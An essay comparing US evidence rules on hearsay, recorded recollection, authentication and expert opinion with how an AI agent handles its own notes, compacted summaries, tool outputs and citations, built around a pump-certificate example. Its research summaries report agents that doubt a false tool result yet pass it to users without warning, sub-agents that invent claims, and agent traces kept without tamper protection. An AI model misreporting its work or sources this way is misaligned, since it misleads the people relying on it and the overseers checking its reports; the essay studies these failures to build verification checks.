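The drafters' original notes to the rule, which Justia reprints, describe the problem more narrowly. A witness who agrees in court that the earlier statement was true has adopted it as testimony. The problem arises when the witness denies making the statement, or admits making it but says it was false. The traditional view was that a jury should not treat such a statement as proof, because the witness made it without an oath or cross-examination, and questioning months later could not make up for that. In *State v. Saporen*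 (1939), the Minnesota Supreme Court wrote of cross-examination that "its strokes fall while the iron is hot", whereas false testimony hardens with time. The federal drafters were not convinced, and remarked that the courts that insisted on this point had, in the same decisions, explored the weaknesses of the earlier statements quite thoroughly.

Congress nevertheless chose a narrow rule. Until December 2026, Rule 801(d)(1)(A) let a jury treat a witness's earlier inconsistent statement as evidence of the facts it stated only if the witness had made it under penalty of perjury at a formal proceeding or in a deposition. Suppose the technician had told a colleague that the pump failed, then testified that it passed. The jury could use the remark to doubt the technician, but not as evidence that the pump failed.

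The 2026 amendment removed the requirement of an oath and a formal proceeding. Under the text in the U.S. Supreme Court's order of 8 April 2026, a witness's earlier statement is not hearsay if it is inconsistent with what the witness says in court and the opposing side can cross-examine the witness about it. According to U.S. Courts, a rule that the Court sends to Congress by the statutory deadline of 1 May takes effect unless Congress legislates otherwise. The Court met that deadline and Congress does not appear to have intervened, so the amendment has been in force since 1 December 2026.

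In the note that the Supreme Court (2026) sent to Congress, the drafting committee conceded that sworn statements are probably more reliable than unsworn ones. But it thought the dangers of hearsay mostly disappear when the speaker is in court and the opposing lawyer can ask about both the statement and the event. Even a flat denial gives the jury something to judge. The committee added that the rule governs "admissibility, not sufficiency", so an earlier statement may be admitted and still be too weak to prove a case.

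This reasoning depends on the witness being able to answer questions. A person can also question an agent about its note, but if the log entry is no longer in the agent's context, the agent can answer only from the note, and its explanation of why it wrote "certified" will be a guess.

Courts are also wary of using a witness's earlier statements to support the same witness's testimony. Rule 801(d)(1)(B) covers an earlier statement that agrees with the testimony only when a party offers it to answer a charge of recent fabrication or improper motive, or to restore the witness's credibility after some other attack. In *Tome v. United States* (1995), the defence argued that a child had invented accounts of abuse by her father so that she could stay with her mother. The Supreme Court held that her earlier statements could answer that charge only if she had made them before the alleged motive arose.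 Similarly, an agent should not give its current claim extra weight for matching an old note if it got the claim from that note.

### Notes made while the facts were fresh

Rule 803(5), in the University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)*, allows a party to use a note about something a witness once knew but can't now recall well enough to testify about fully and accurately. The witness must have made or adopted the note while the matter was fresh in their memory, and it must accurately reflect what they knew. A lawyer may then read the note aloud, but only the opposing side may put the document itself into evidence, so that jurors don't give it more weight than spoken testimony.

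The rule requires that the witness has forgotten, although the drafters acknowledged in their notes that a bad memory adds nothing to a record's accuracy (official text, govinfo, 2021). They included the requirement because lawyers and claim adjusters would otherwise prepare written statements for witnesses to use instead of testifying. That concern doesn't apply to agents, but they still have a good reason to prefer the original. If an agent can reopen the log, relying on its note instead saves one step but carries over any mistake in the note.

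Line (c) would fail Rule 803(5) even if the log had disappeared. The agent once knew that a log contained the words "pump passed", but never knew that the pump had a certificate. It wrote the note forty steps after reading the entry, and the note doesn't match the entry.

A witness may also look at a note to refresh their memory, and then testify from memory. The note is not then evidence, so it doesn't have to meet the conditions of Rule 803(5). Judge Learned Hand observed in *United States v. Rappy* (1946) that a song or a scent can revive a memory, and so can a statement known to be false. But the witness might recite the note instead of remembering, so Rule 612 entitles the opposing side to see it, question the witness about it and introduce the relevant parts. If the witness consulted the note before testifying, the opposing side has these rights only if the court decides that justice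 requires them.

The closest a language model can come to refreshing its memory is to use the note to find this building's log, reopen the log and reason from its contents. The model has no separate memory of the log that the note could bring back.

### Burge on memory within an argument

Philosophers have argued over whether relying on one's own earlier step needs any justification. Roderick Chisholm held that when a proof is too long to keep in mind at once, the person following it relies partly on the premise that their memory is accurate, which mathematics can't establish. Tyler Burge's *Content Preservation* (1993) rejects this, arguing that memory within an argument keeps an earlier step available with whatever justification it had, without adding a premise such as "I remember proving step 3". If memory did add such premises, almost every proof would contain premises about the prover's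 mind, because even a short proof takes time to follow. Remembering an event is different because the memory adds new information to the argument, such as what a gauge showed on Tuesday.

Burge's position is more permissive than the law's. He thinks a person may also accept other people's words if they are intelligible and there is no stronger reason not to. So he would not need to decide whether line (c) was memory or testimony before letting the agent start by trusting it.

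But preserving a justification can't improve it, and line (c) doesn't preserve one. The agent had some support for "the contractor reported a pass", but that support doesn't transfer to "certified", which is a different claim. A note that repeated the clerk's entry word for word would fit Burge's account much better, because it would carry the report forward with the same limited support it had when the agent first read it.

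People often keep a belief after forgetting their reasons for it. Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that this is almost unavoidable, because nobody can keep track of the grounds for everything they believe. He advised people to give up a belief only if they come to think their reasons for it were bad. An experiment by Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) shows a drawback of this policy. Students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received invented scores. After the experimenters admitted that the scores were invented, students with high scores still rated their own ability more highly than students with low scores did. Harman's argument about forgetting is weaker for an agent, which can store its whole trace on disk and search it.

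### Hume's argument about checking

If the agent shouldn't simply trust its earlier steps, it could check them, but then it might have to check the checking. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739, book 1, part 4, section 1) that such repeated checking would destroy all belief. Even in arithmetic, where the rules are certain, people make mistakes, so they should be a little less than certain of any result. Their estimate of how often they make mistakes may also be wrong, which gives them another reason for doubt. Their judgment of that estimate may be wrong too, and so on. Hume thought that each doubt reduces confidence in the original result, and that no finite amount of confidence can survive an infinite number of reductions.

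That last step is mathematically wrong, because each reduction may be smaller than the one before. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.99, then by 0.999 and so on forever gives about 0.89.

There is also little reason to think that each further doubt lowers the belief. Let r be the probability that the agent reasoned correctly, and b the probability that its conclusion is true even if it didn't. If correct reasoning from true premises guarantees a true conclusion, the probability of the conclusion is

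r + (1 − r)b.

With r at 0.9 and b at 0.5, this is 0.95. If the agent is unsure about r and thinks 0.85 and 0.95 equally likely, the average is still 0.9, so the result is still 0.95. An uncertain estimate may be too low as well as too high. Hume's first step is more defensible, because someone who starts out certain can only become less confident. Even if r fell to zero, the probability would fall only to b.

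Actually checking an argument, rather than just worrying about checking it, often raises confidence in it. Hume himself noted that mathematicians trust a proof more each time they go through it, and more still when friends approve. Suppose an argument has a 10% chance of containing an error, and a check catches 60% of errors and raises no false alarms. If the check finds nothing, the chance of an error falls to 0.04/0.94, or about 4.3%. A second clean check lowers it to about 1.7% if it misses errors independently of the first. If both checks miss the same errors, the second doesn't lower it further.

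Hume did not expect anybody to lose all their beliefs. He thought the mind soon stops following such strained reasoning, and that belief is more a matter of feeling than of thought. An agent can't count on stopping naturally, so it needs a rule for when to stop.

Rereading the note doesn't help verify line (c), however many times the agent does it. Ludwig Wittgenstein compared this kind of checking to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its report was true. If the agent reopened the log once, it would see that the entry didn't contain the word "certified".

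### Steps in view and steps that have gone

Line (e) is a derivation: a certificate from May 2025 that lasts 24 months runs to May 2027. The agent can redo that calculation at any time, because the premises and the step are both on the page. It doesn't need to trust its earlier self. (The premises may be false, but that is a different fault.)

Line (c) is a summary, and the agent can check it against line (b) as long as line (b) is available. If the agent has lost line (b) and can't reopen the log, its own summary is its only evidence that the pump was certified. Burge's comparison with a proof no longer helps then, and the agent ought to treat the summary like a report from a stranger with a known tendency to paraphrase.

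What counts as lost depends on the software. An agent may be unable to see an old tool result but still be able to fetch it from storage. It can then recover the grounds if the note records where to look.

### What a model does with its own mistakes

An agent can misuse its earlier steps even when it can see all of them. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that matched five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers scored whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, so one mistake did not automatically make every later turn wrong.

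If a model got every step right with the same probability p, independently of the others, its probability of completing t steps without an error would be pᵗ. At 99% per step, that falls to one half after about 69 steps. The real models became less accurate as the task went on. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Even with a clean history, accuracy was generally lower than at the start, so length alone had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were nearly perfect on turn 100 with a clean history, but they too got worse when the history contained mistakes. A likely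 explanation is that models learn in training to continue the pattern of the preceding text, so a history full of wrong answers makes another wrong answer more likely.

Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which write out reasoning before answering, were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, though such text may not fully reflect the real computation. Telling models to recheck earlier totals worked less well. It helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled the context sooner and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking. Hiding older turns helped, but unlike most real tasks, a running total needs only the latest value.

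Sinha and colleagues also reviewed failed runs from three more realistic agent tests. They estimated that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These are rough judgments based on other people's annotations, and an agent stuck in a loop may simply have had a bad plan.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked a related question: when a model leaves an error uncorrected, is it unable to spot the error, or does it fail to look because the error is its own? Tsui took about 2,000 problems, from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics, and put the same wrong answer or faulty working in one of two places. In one condition it was in the user's message. In the other it was at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. Tsui defined the blind spot as

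1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

Across 14 models without a reasoning mode, the rate of recovery from errors was on average 64.5% lower when the errors were in the model's own replies than when the same errors were in users' messages. At that average, a model that recovered from 80% of the errors in users' messages would recover from only about 28% of them in its own replies.

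The models had the ability to correct their own errors but weren't using it. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3%. Most of the ordinary training examples Tsui examined contained no phrases of self-correction, and further training one model on 5,306 examples rich in such phrases cut its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot on average, with exceptions such as a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 that scored 49% on the easiest questions and almost zero on the hardest. The design can't show that authorship itself causes the effect, because an error in the user's message also sits in an earlier turn, and Tsui limits the conclusion accordingly.

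The errors in that comparison were planted. Tsui also collected errors that models had made on their own and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models as if a user had written them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors, and probably lacked the ability to catch some of the rest. In the earlier calculation, a check that catches 10.8% of errors would lower a 10% chance of error only to about 9.0%. Showing an agent its own note as if someone else had written it therefore seems a poor substitute for giving it the source.

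A model can also have the right evidence and reach a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave models factual claims with evidence attached and allowed them to answer "conflicting". Xu explained that label in detail, told the models not to pick a side when it applied, and demonstrated it three times. On 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as conflicting, four models still picked a side in 21.3% to 48.0% of cases, and a three-model panel did so in 18.7%. For the claim "face masks cause hypoxia", the panel had evidence against the claim for healthy people and a qualification about lung patients who wear N-95 masks for long periods. It labeled the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 0.96.

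Xu then asked the models in a fresh conversation whether the evidence was materially two-sided. This test proved valid for two of the models. They answered yes for about two thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly picked a side, and for fewer than 12% of those where picking a side was right. So these two models could often identify the conflict when asked directly. However, nobody has independently confirmed the dataset's "conflicting" labels.

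An agent that records only "refuted" after such a ruling loses half the evidence. If it later returns to the evidence and answers "conflicting", it has in effect made an inconsistent statement. Both answers are worth keeping until the agent has checked the evidence again, and the later one isn't better just because it is more recent.

### When a summary replaces the history

The models in these experiments are mostly from 2024 and 2025, and agents that reason before they answer seem much less prone to both problems. But the thinking models in the running-total task still had the dictionary and every earlier word in their context, while agents on long tasks often no longer have all their source material and earlier work in theirs.

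A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When an agent's history grows too long, the usual remedy is compaction, in which a language model replaces the history with a summary that the agent continues from. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems now do this well before the window is full, because models become less accurate as their context grows. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that compaction removes 90% to 99% of the text, and that a second run may not keep the same information.

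Some of the damage is lost information. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a web-research task in which a summary, made at a fixed interval, interrupted a line of reasoning and dropped four facts the agent had verified, so the agent had to guess.

Invented or altered claims are harder to deal with than lost ones. An agent that notices a gap can search again, but a false entry looks like any other. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that errors in a summary can't be detected from the compacted context alone, which is also the difficulty with line (c). *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 sets of compaction instructions from widely used agent systems and found that most ask for decisions and next steps. After compaction, the agent also can't tell a plan the summarizer made up from a fact established by its surroundings. "Treat the pump as certified"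 might begin as a working assumption, and one summary later the agent might believe it had found out that the pump was certified.

*CompAct-Bench* (2026) tested whether agents could still finish long tasks after their context was compacted into a summary partway through. It used only runs that agents had originally completed. Claude Opus 5, the strongest model tested, succeeded 68.5% of the time, and the average across models was 56.7%. Agents that had lost information or progress often repeated work until their budget ran out. Compaction may not explain every failure, because an agent that finishes a task once won't necessarily finish it again. The scores also don't separate omissions from false entries, and false entries matter more for the question of what an agent should believe.

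### Checks for notes and summaries

The rules for witnesses and the experiments point to much the same practice:

1. Write a note while its source is still in the context. Copy the words that matter, record where they came from, and mark inferences and plans as such.
2. Before a summary replaces the history, compare its entries with the history. Remove or relabel any that the history doesn't support.
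3. Before relying on a note, reopen the source if possible and reason from that.
4. If the source is out of reach, rely on the note only if the record shows that the agent wrote it directly from the source. Otherwise keep it in the form "an earlier note states that..." and don't build on it.
5. If a note and a later claim disagree, keep both until the source settles the matter. If they agree because one came from the other, count them once.

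The requirement to write while the source is in view comes from Rule 803(5), and using a note as a pointer is the nearest equivalent to refreshing a memory under Rule 612. A better note about the pump would have been "maintenance log, clerk's entry: 'contractor says pump passed, 12 May 2025'; no certificate seen." It is longer than "pump certified May 2025", but the agent could not have built line (e) on it without noticing that something was missing.

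*Prune the Summary, Not the History* proposes a version of the second check that removes unsupported entries before the agent sees the summary. It makes sense to do this during compaction, while the history is still available for comparison. The model that makes the comparison may make mistakes, but comparing "certified" with "passed" is easier than finding a flaw in a conclusion with nothing to compare it to. The comparison also avoids Hume's regress because it ends at the log. It can show that the log supports the note, but not that the log is true.

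The agent won't know in advance which notes its answer will depend on. A pointer to the source takes only a few words, so the agent can attach one to every note and wait to reopen the sources until it knows which notes matter.

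## Authentication: is the item what the agent takes it to be?

An agent that reopens a log to check its note still has to open the right log. In law, authentication means showing that an item is what someone says it is, which doesn't establish that its content is true.

### A low threshold

Rule 901(a) requires whoever offers an item to produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that it is what they claim. A letter meets this standard if a reasonable jury could believe it is genuine, even if the judge does not. In notes printed with the rule in the U.S. Code's *Article IX. Authentication and Identification* (2011), the drafters treat authentication as part of relevance, because a telephone call may have no bearing on a case if nobody can show who was speaking. They add that an authentic item may still be inadmissible, for instance as hearsay.

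The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) finds similar wording in Rule 104 confusing. The proposed amendment to that rule would remove the wording but would not change Rule 901(a).

One example in Rule 901(b) of what satisfies the requirement is an item's distinctive characteristics, such as its appearance or contents, taken together with the circumstances. A letter may show knowledge that only one person had, or reply to another letter already known to be genuine. But the drafters report that courts agree a caller's statement of their own identity is not enough. A contractor's name at the top of a page is similarly weak evidence that the contractor wrote it.

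*Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes a recent use of distinctive characteristics. In *State v. Amyda*, the Iowa Supreme Court considered a video of a sexual assault. The victim recognized her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand, but the police never found the device that recorded it. The court held that her testimony was enough to authenticate the video. The defence had pointed out that AI can fabricate convincing videos, but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this one.

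This approach assumes that people can tell genuine from synthetic media, or at least know when they can't. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) introduces a paper by three Florida State scholars who question that assumption. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) mentions a Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, which the committee had drafted but not approved. Under the draft, anyone alleging a deepfake would first have to produce some evidence of fabrication. The party offering the item would then have to prove that it was more likely genuine than not, according to the law firm Baker Botts. OpenAI and Meta have warned that deepfakes could cause trouble for the courts, though IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) notes that few cases have come up so far.

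An agent could sensibly work in the same two stages, accepting an ordinary document on modest evidence and asking for more if something specific looks wrong, such as a serial number that doesn't match.

### A genuine log and the wrong pump

An authentic document can still be false. If the contractor never tested the pump but told the clerk that it had passed, the log is genuine, and checking its authenticity would not reveal the lie.

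The agent can also reach a true conclusion from the wrong record. Suppose it opened the log for an identical pump in the next building, and the manager's pump happened to pass a test in the same week. The agent's claim that the manager's pump passed is true, but the log doesn't support it, because the agent would have read the same entry and given the same answer if the manager's pump had failed.

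Doubt about which pump the log describes also reduces the weight of the entry. In the earlier illustration, clerks wrote an entry like this for 90% of certified pumps and 30% of uncertified ones, giving a likelihood ratio of 3:1. Now let m be the probability that the log belongs to another pump, and suppose that 60% of other pumps have such an entry, whatever the state of this one. The ratio becomes

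[0.9(1 − m) + 0.6m] / [0.3(1 − m) + 0.6m].

A 10% chance that the log is the wrong one lowers it to about 2.6, and a 50% chance lowers it to about 1.7. Under Rule 901(a), a court might well admit a log that was only slightly more likely than not to be the right one, but the agent would still need to account for that doubt in its conclusion.

### Processes, certificates and hashes

A party can authenticate a machine's output under Rule 901(b)(9) with evidence that describes the process and shows that it "produces an accurate result". The drafters had X-rays and computers in mind. Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has let a qualified person certify this in writing instead of testifying in court (*How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* sets out the text). LexBlog gives the example of a computer's record of which USB devices were connected to it. The certificate would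 describe how the operating system records connections, why the process is accurate, and how the printout reflects the stored record.

Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, which people usually authenticate by hash value. A hash value is a number that an algorithm computes from a file's contents. Identical files have the same value, and changing even one character almost always changes it. If the software running the agent computes a hash when the scanned log arrives and another before the agent quotes from it, matching values show that the file stayed the same in between, but not whether it was altered before it arrived.

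Anyone who can change both the file and the stored hash can make them match, so the hash should be kept where the agent can't edit it. Wang and colleagues distinguish a trace that software only logs from one that is protected against later changes. They reviewed descriptions of systems that record agents' work and found no such protection reported.

Chain of custody covers more of an item's history. In the drafters' example, a witness testifies that narcotics were taken from the accused and accounts for their custody until trial, including during laboratory analysis. For the maintenance log, the record would cover the original paper page and its scanning, upload and conversion to text, with a time and a responsible person or program for each step. The conversions need the most attention because they alter the item. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend observes in its notes on a 2026 panel discussion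 that a witness may be able to say that evidence came directly from a system without being able to explain what the system did to it. An agent is in much the same position when a tool gives it text extracted from an image.

Some lawyers want to abolish Rule 901(b)(9). *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*'s online edition, describes the dispute. The legal scholar Edward Imwinkelried argues that the rule doesn't belong among rules on authentication because it concerns whether a system works, not whether a particular item is genuine. Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, agreed that the rule confuses authenticity with reliability, but warned that repeal might make it harder to authenticate the output of simple machines such as electric scales. In November 2025 the committee called the rule "an odd fit" but declined to remove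 it without further study.

The essay examines 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discuss the rule. Nearly all concerned phones, computers, GPS or similar devices, and in only two had the party offering the evidence relied on the rule. Repeal might therefore change little, although courts don't write opinions about evidence that both sides accept, such as a scale reading, so these cases may understate how often the rule is used. The confusion also has practical effects. One court, following an earlier decision, suggested that authenticating Google Earth screenshots required proof that Google Earth was reliable and accurate, which is much more than proof that they came from Google Earth. The essay still concludes that the rule should perhaps stay for now. Proposed Rule 707 would test the reliability of AI output, but without the existing rule, other computer records might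 escape any check on their accuracy.

An agent can avoid the confusion by separately recording whether a tool returned this text and how often that tool's text is right.

### Four checks on a trace

These ways of authenticating an item suggest four questions for a reasoning trace:

1. Does the quoted sentence occur in the stored page?
2. Did the logged tool call return this text?
3. Is this the version that applied on the relevant date?
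4. Is this the right pump?

Ordinary software can answer the first two questions if the trace is complete. *TRACER* requires a quoted passage to come from the specific numbered call that the agent cites, so an agent can't splice together text from two calls. If the pump log reads "contractor says pump passed", a simple search would accept the quote "pump passed", so the check should also return the surrounding sentence.

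*VeriCUA* (2026), a system for checking agents that operate computers, rejects any citation that matches no executed call. It also separates what a file or database shows from what the agent reports having done, and the agent's report alone can't establish that it met a requirement. For some optional tools, *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) also repeats the cited call if the call only reads data. If a web page has changed since the first call, the second result may differ even though the agent quoted the first one correctly. A stored copy of the first result would show whether the page had changed or the agent had misquoted the result.

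Genuine tool output can still mislead. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research system at the Pilsudski Institute in New York whose tools worked correctly but printed text that omitted important limits, such as a cap on the number of results. In one test, models checking the answers accepted wrong ones 90 times out of 90, and rejected them 90 times out of 90 after Jeffries repaired the wording. An agent told "no failed tests found" needs to know whether the tool searched the whole log or only its first page.

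The third check is harder because records of changes are often incomplete. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, used 48 internet technical standards that later standards had replaced. They asked four models to review answers citing the old ones. Each model saw the dates, titles and abstracts of both documents, with direct statements of the replacement removed. With a correct record of replacements, the models caught nearly every outdated citation. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated standards as in force:

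| Model | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded" didn't help, even though the new wording was true. Warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every model except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms. The sample is small and covers only one kind of document. Still, the results suggest that an agent should compare the documents and not treat a gap in a register as proof that nothing has changed.

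### Telling similar sources apart

*ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) studies something close to the right-pump problem in medical agents, which combine patient records with published research. Suppose an agent writes that, according to the patient's chart, a drug reduced deaths, when the evidence for this comes from a clinical trial. A checker that pools all the evidence would find support for the claim about the drug and miss the wrong attribution.

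ProvenanceGuard splits an answer into claims and, for each one, picks the source closest in meaning. A small model estimates whether that source supports the claim, other checks look for missing numbers, dates and identifiers, and a classifier combines the results. ProvenanceGuard then compares the chosen source with the one the answer names or implies, and blocks the whole answer if any claim fails.

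On 361 test claims, ProvenanceGuard blocked 99.3% of those it should have, but about a third of the claims it blocked were acceptable. It chose the right source for 85.8% of the 260 claims that had an identifiable one. Its combined score for blocking was 0.802, against 0.783 for MiniCheck, a checker that doesn't distinguish between sources. The test used only 40 traces and the margin of error was wide (0.664 to 0.900), so there is little evidence that ProvenanceGuard blocks bad claims better than MiniCheck. Its main advantage is that it identifies a claim's source.

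It did much worse on a harder benchmark with many similar sources, where it found the right source for only 50.3% of claims. On 122 claims where the candidates included a record on the same topic but for the wrong patient, it found the right source 39.2% of the time, and got both the source and its relation to the claim right only 12.7% of the time.

Two pump logs from the same contractor would look just as alike. If the log contains serial numbers and addresses, checking for exact matches should work better here than measuring similarity of meaning. If it doesn't, the agent should say that it hasn't confirmed which pump the log describes.

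ProvenanceGuard also caught all 50 attribution errors that Alvarez and colleagues planted, but these errors swapped patient records with literature, and those are easier to tell apart than two patients' charts. The study doesn't show how often agents make such mistakes unprompted, because the ordinary traces rarely contained two kinds of source.

### Originals, copies and summaries

Rule 1002 generally requires the original of a writing, recording or photograph to prove its content. A technician who ran the test can testify, without producing the test sheet, that the pump passed. But proving what a certificate says ordinarily requires the certificate itself, which the pump trace does not include.

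Under Rule 1003, a duplicate such as a photocopy or scan is usually as good as the original. The exceptions are a genuine question about the original's authenticity, or circumstances that would make it unfair to use the copy. Rule 1004 allows other evidence of the content in four situations:

- the originals are lost or destroyed, and not through bad faith by the party offering the evidence;
- no available court process can obtain an original;
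- the opposing party had the original, knew that its content would be at issue and failed to produce it;
- the document has little to do with a controlling issue.

For an agent, a stored copy of the page would usually count as a duplicate, while a paraphrase would not. Before relying on a paraphrase, the agent should record what happened when it tried to get the page.

The U.S. Code's *Rule 1006. Summaries to Prove Content* lets a court admit a summary of material too voluminous to examine conveniently in court. The underlying material must be admissible, and the other parties must be able to examine or copy it. A sub-agent's summary of 300 pages of maintenance records should therefore come with access to those pages, and the agent's own summaries should come with access to their sources.

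### What a checker needs to see

A second model that checks an agent's work also needs the source. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied the material they gave to checker models but kept the prompts and scoring the same. In one example, a user asked what it cost to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had found didn't settle the question. A checker that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

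Kumar and colleagues also tested whether a checker could use a correct reference answer in place of the source. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items the checker flags and the share of sound items it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. On news summaries, the checker scored 0.552 with a reference summary and 0.565 with only the summary under review. One likely reason is that an article can have many correct summaries, so a summary can differ from the reference without being wrong. The reference did help on questions with a single right answer.

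In another experiment, giving the checker the source raised recall, the share of real errors it found, by 0.322. The source has to be the right one, though, because a plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. A checker given the pump log for the next building might similarly object to an accurate answer.

A better checker didn't make up for a missing source. Across three models with very different prices, the best score without the source was 0.587, and the worst score with it was 0.775. Giving the checker only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the recall. Kumar and colleagues wrote down their predictions in advance, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met their criterion, so the measurements deserve more trust than the theory behind them.

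### Citations that don't support the claim

A link to the right document can still leave a claim unsupported. Wang and colleagues separate several relations that people often treat as one, and the pump shows the difference:

- **Citation present:** the agent's answer links to the maintenance log.
- **Source relevant:** the log is about the manager's pump.
- **Claim supported:** the log's content justifies the answer, which it doesn't here.
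- **Contradiction:** another item conflicts with the claim, such as a later entry recording a failed test.
- **Evidence omitted:** the agent retrieved that later entry but left it out of the answer.

Checking each citation separately won't reveal omitted evidence. For that, somebody has to compare the answer with everything the agent retrieved.

*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluated research reports by 14 models and found that they consistently gave working links to relevant pages. Every provider did worst on factual accuracy, which fell further when the models searched more. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined where such errors arise in multi-agent research systems. In two systems with stronger models, the main error was inventing claims among the lower-level agents and citation errors in the agent coordinating them. A system with smaller models invented claims at every stage.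 These cases would be hard to tell apart by checking only the final report.

### Genuine tool results with false content

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested what agents do when a tool returns false information. They replaced correct information in tool results with plausible errors, such as naming a former German chancellor instead of the current one. On average, 14 models used the false content in their final answers 68.0% of the time when it came from web search, 40.1% when it came from a sub-agent and 35.5% when it came from a tool that runs code.

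Some of this is reasonable, because people give agents tools to supply information the models lack. So Yang and colleagues also looked at questions the models had answered correctly without a tool. The false result still replaced the right answer in 56.4% of cases with search, 26.8% with the sub-agent and 33.5% with code. In a smaller search test of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, the rates ranged from 33.3% to 40.0%.

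Some agents questioned a result in their reasoning, or stated the correct answer, and then gave the user the false one without a warning. Instructions to verify results reduced the problem for all three tools and mostly preserved accuracy when the tools were right. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) found a similar weakness in agents that analyse data. Three agent systems running a GPT model completed 92% to 99% of tasks with clean tool results. Corrupted results lowered those rates by 26 to 39 percentage points. Neither study measures how often tools return false information in ordinary use.

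### Claims from training

The agent recalled the 24-month figure from training, so authentication can establish little about it. The trace can show that the model generated the figure at a particular step, but not where the figure came from. Asking the model again would show only whether it repeats the answer.

The figure may still be true. Without a tool, all 14 models that Yang and colleagues tested correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading corrupted search results.

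The agent can look for a regulation or contract that gives the certificate's term. If it finds one, it should rely on that document, after checking that it is the right version and covers the right type of pump. Citing the document doesn't show that the model learned the figure there, but the agent no longer needs to know that. If it finds nothing, it should label the figure as recalled and tell the manager that the May 2027 expiry date assumes a 24-month term.

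## Inferences, expert opinion and whether the trace shows the real reasoning

Line (e) of the pump trace gives the certificate's expiry as May 2027. The agent worked out that date, which does not appear in any document it read. A conclusion like this can be wrong even if every document is genuine and everyone who contributed to it was honest.

Courts mostly want witnesses to describe what they saw and leave conclusions to the fact-finder. Experts are the main exception, and the legal conditions on their opinions suit an agent's inferences fairly well.

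### What an expert has to show

Under Rule 702, a qualified expert may give an opinion if the party offering it shows that each of these is more likely than not:

1. the expert's specialized knowledge will help the fact-finder;
2. the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
3. it comes from reliable principles and methods;
4. the opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

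Much of this goes back to *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether the anti-nausea drug Bendectin caused birth defects. The Supreme Court told trial judges to examine an expert's method themselves instead of only asking whether the field accepted it. They could also ask whether anyone had tested the method, whether it had gone through peer review, how often it gave wrong results and whether any standards governed its use. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court added that a judge may reject an opinion if only the expert's say-so connects it to the data. Even so, many courts went on treating Rule 702's requirements as questions of weight. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, that is why a 2023 amendment wrote the more-likely-than-not standard into the rule.

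Line (e) fails the second requirement because its only evidence that the certificate dates from May 2025 is line (c), the agent's own faulty note. On the third requirement, the general method is sound, since adding a term to a start date gives an expiry date. But only the agent's say-so supports the 24-month term, which is the problem in *Joiner*.

The fourth requirement is easy to overlook when the arithmetic is right. The 24-month term might run from the test or from the day the contractor issued the certificate. If it runs from a test on 12 May 2025, the certificate expires on 12 May 2027, and "runs to May 2027" will mislead a manager who asks on 20 May. If it runs from the date of issue and the contractor issued the certificate three weeks after the test, it expires in June. The term might also apply to electric pumps but not diesel ones, or a major repair might end the certificate early.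 An agent could make any of these mistakes even after finding the correct regulation.

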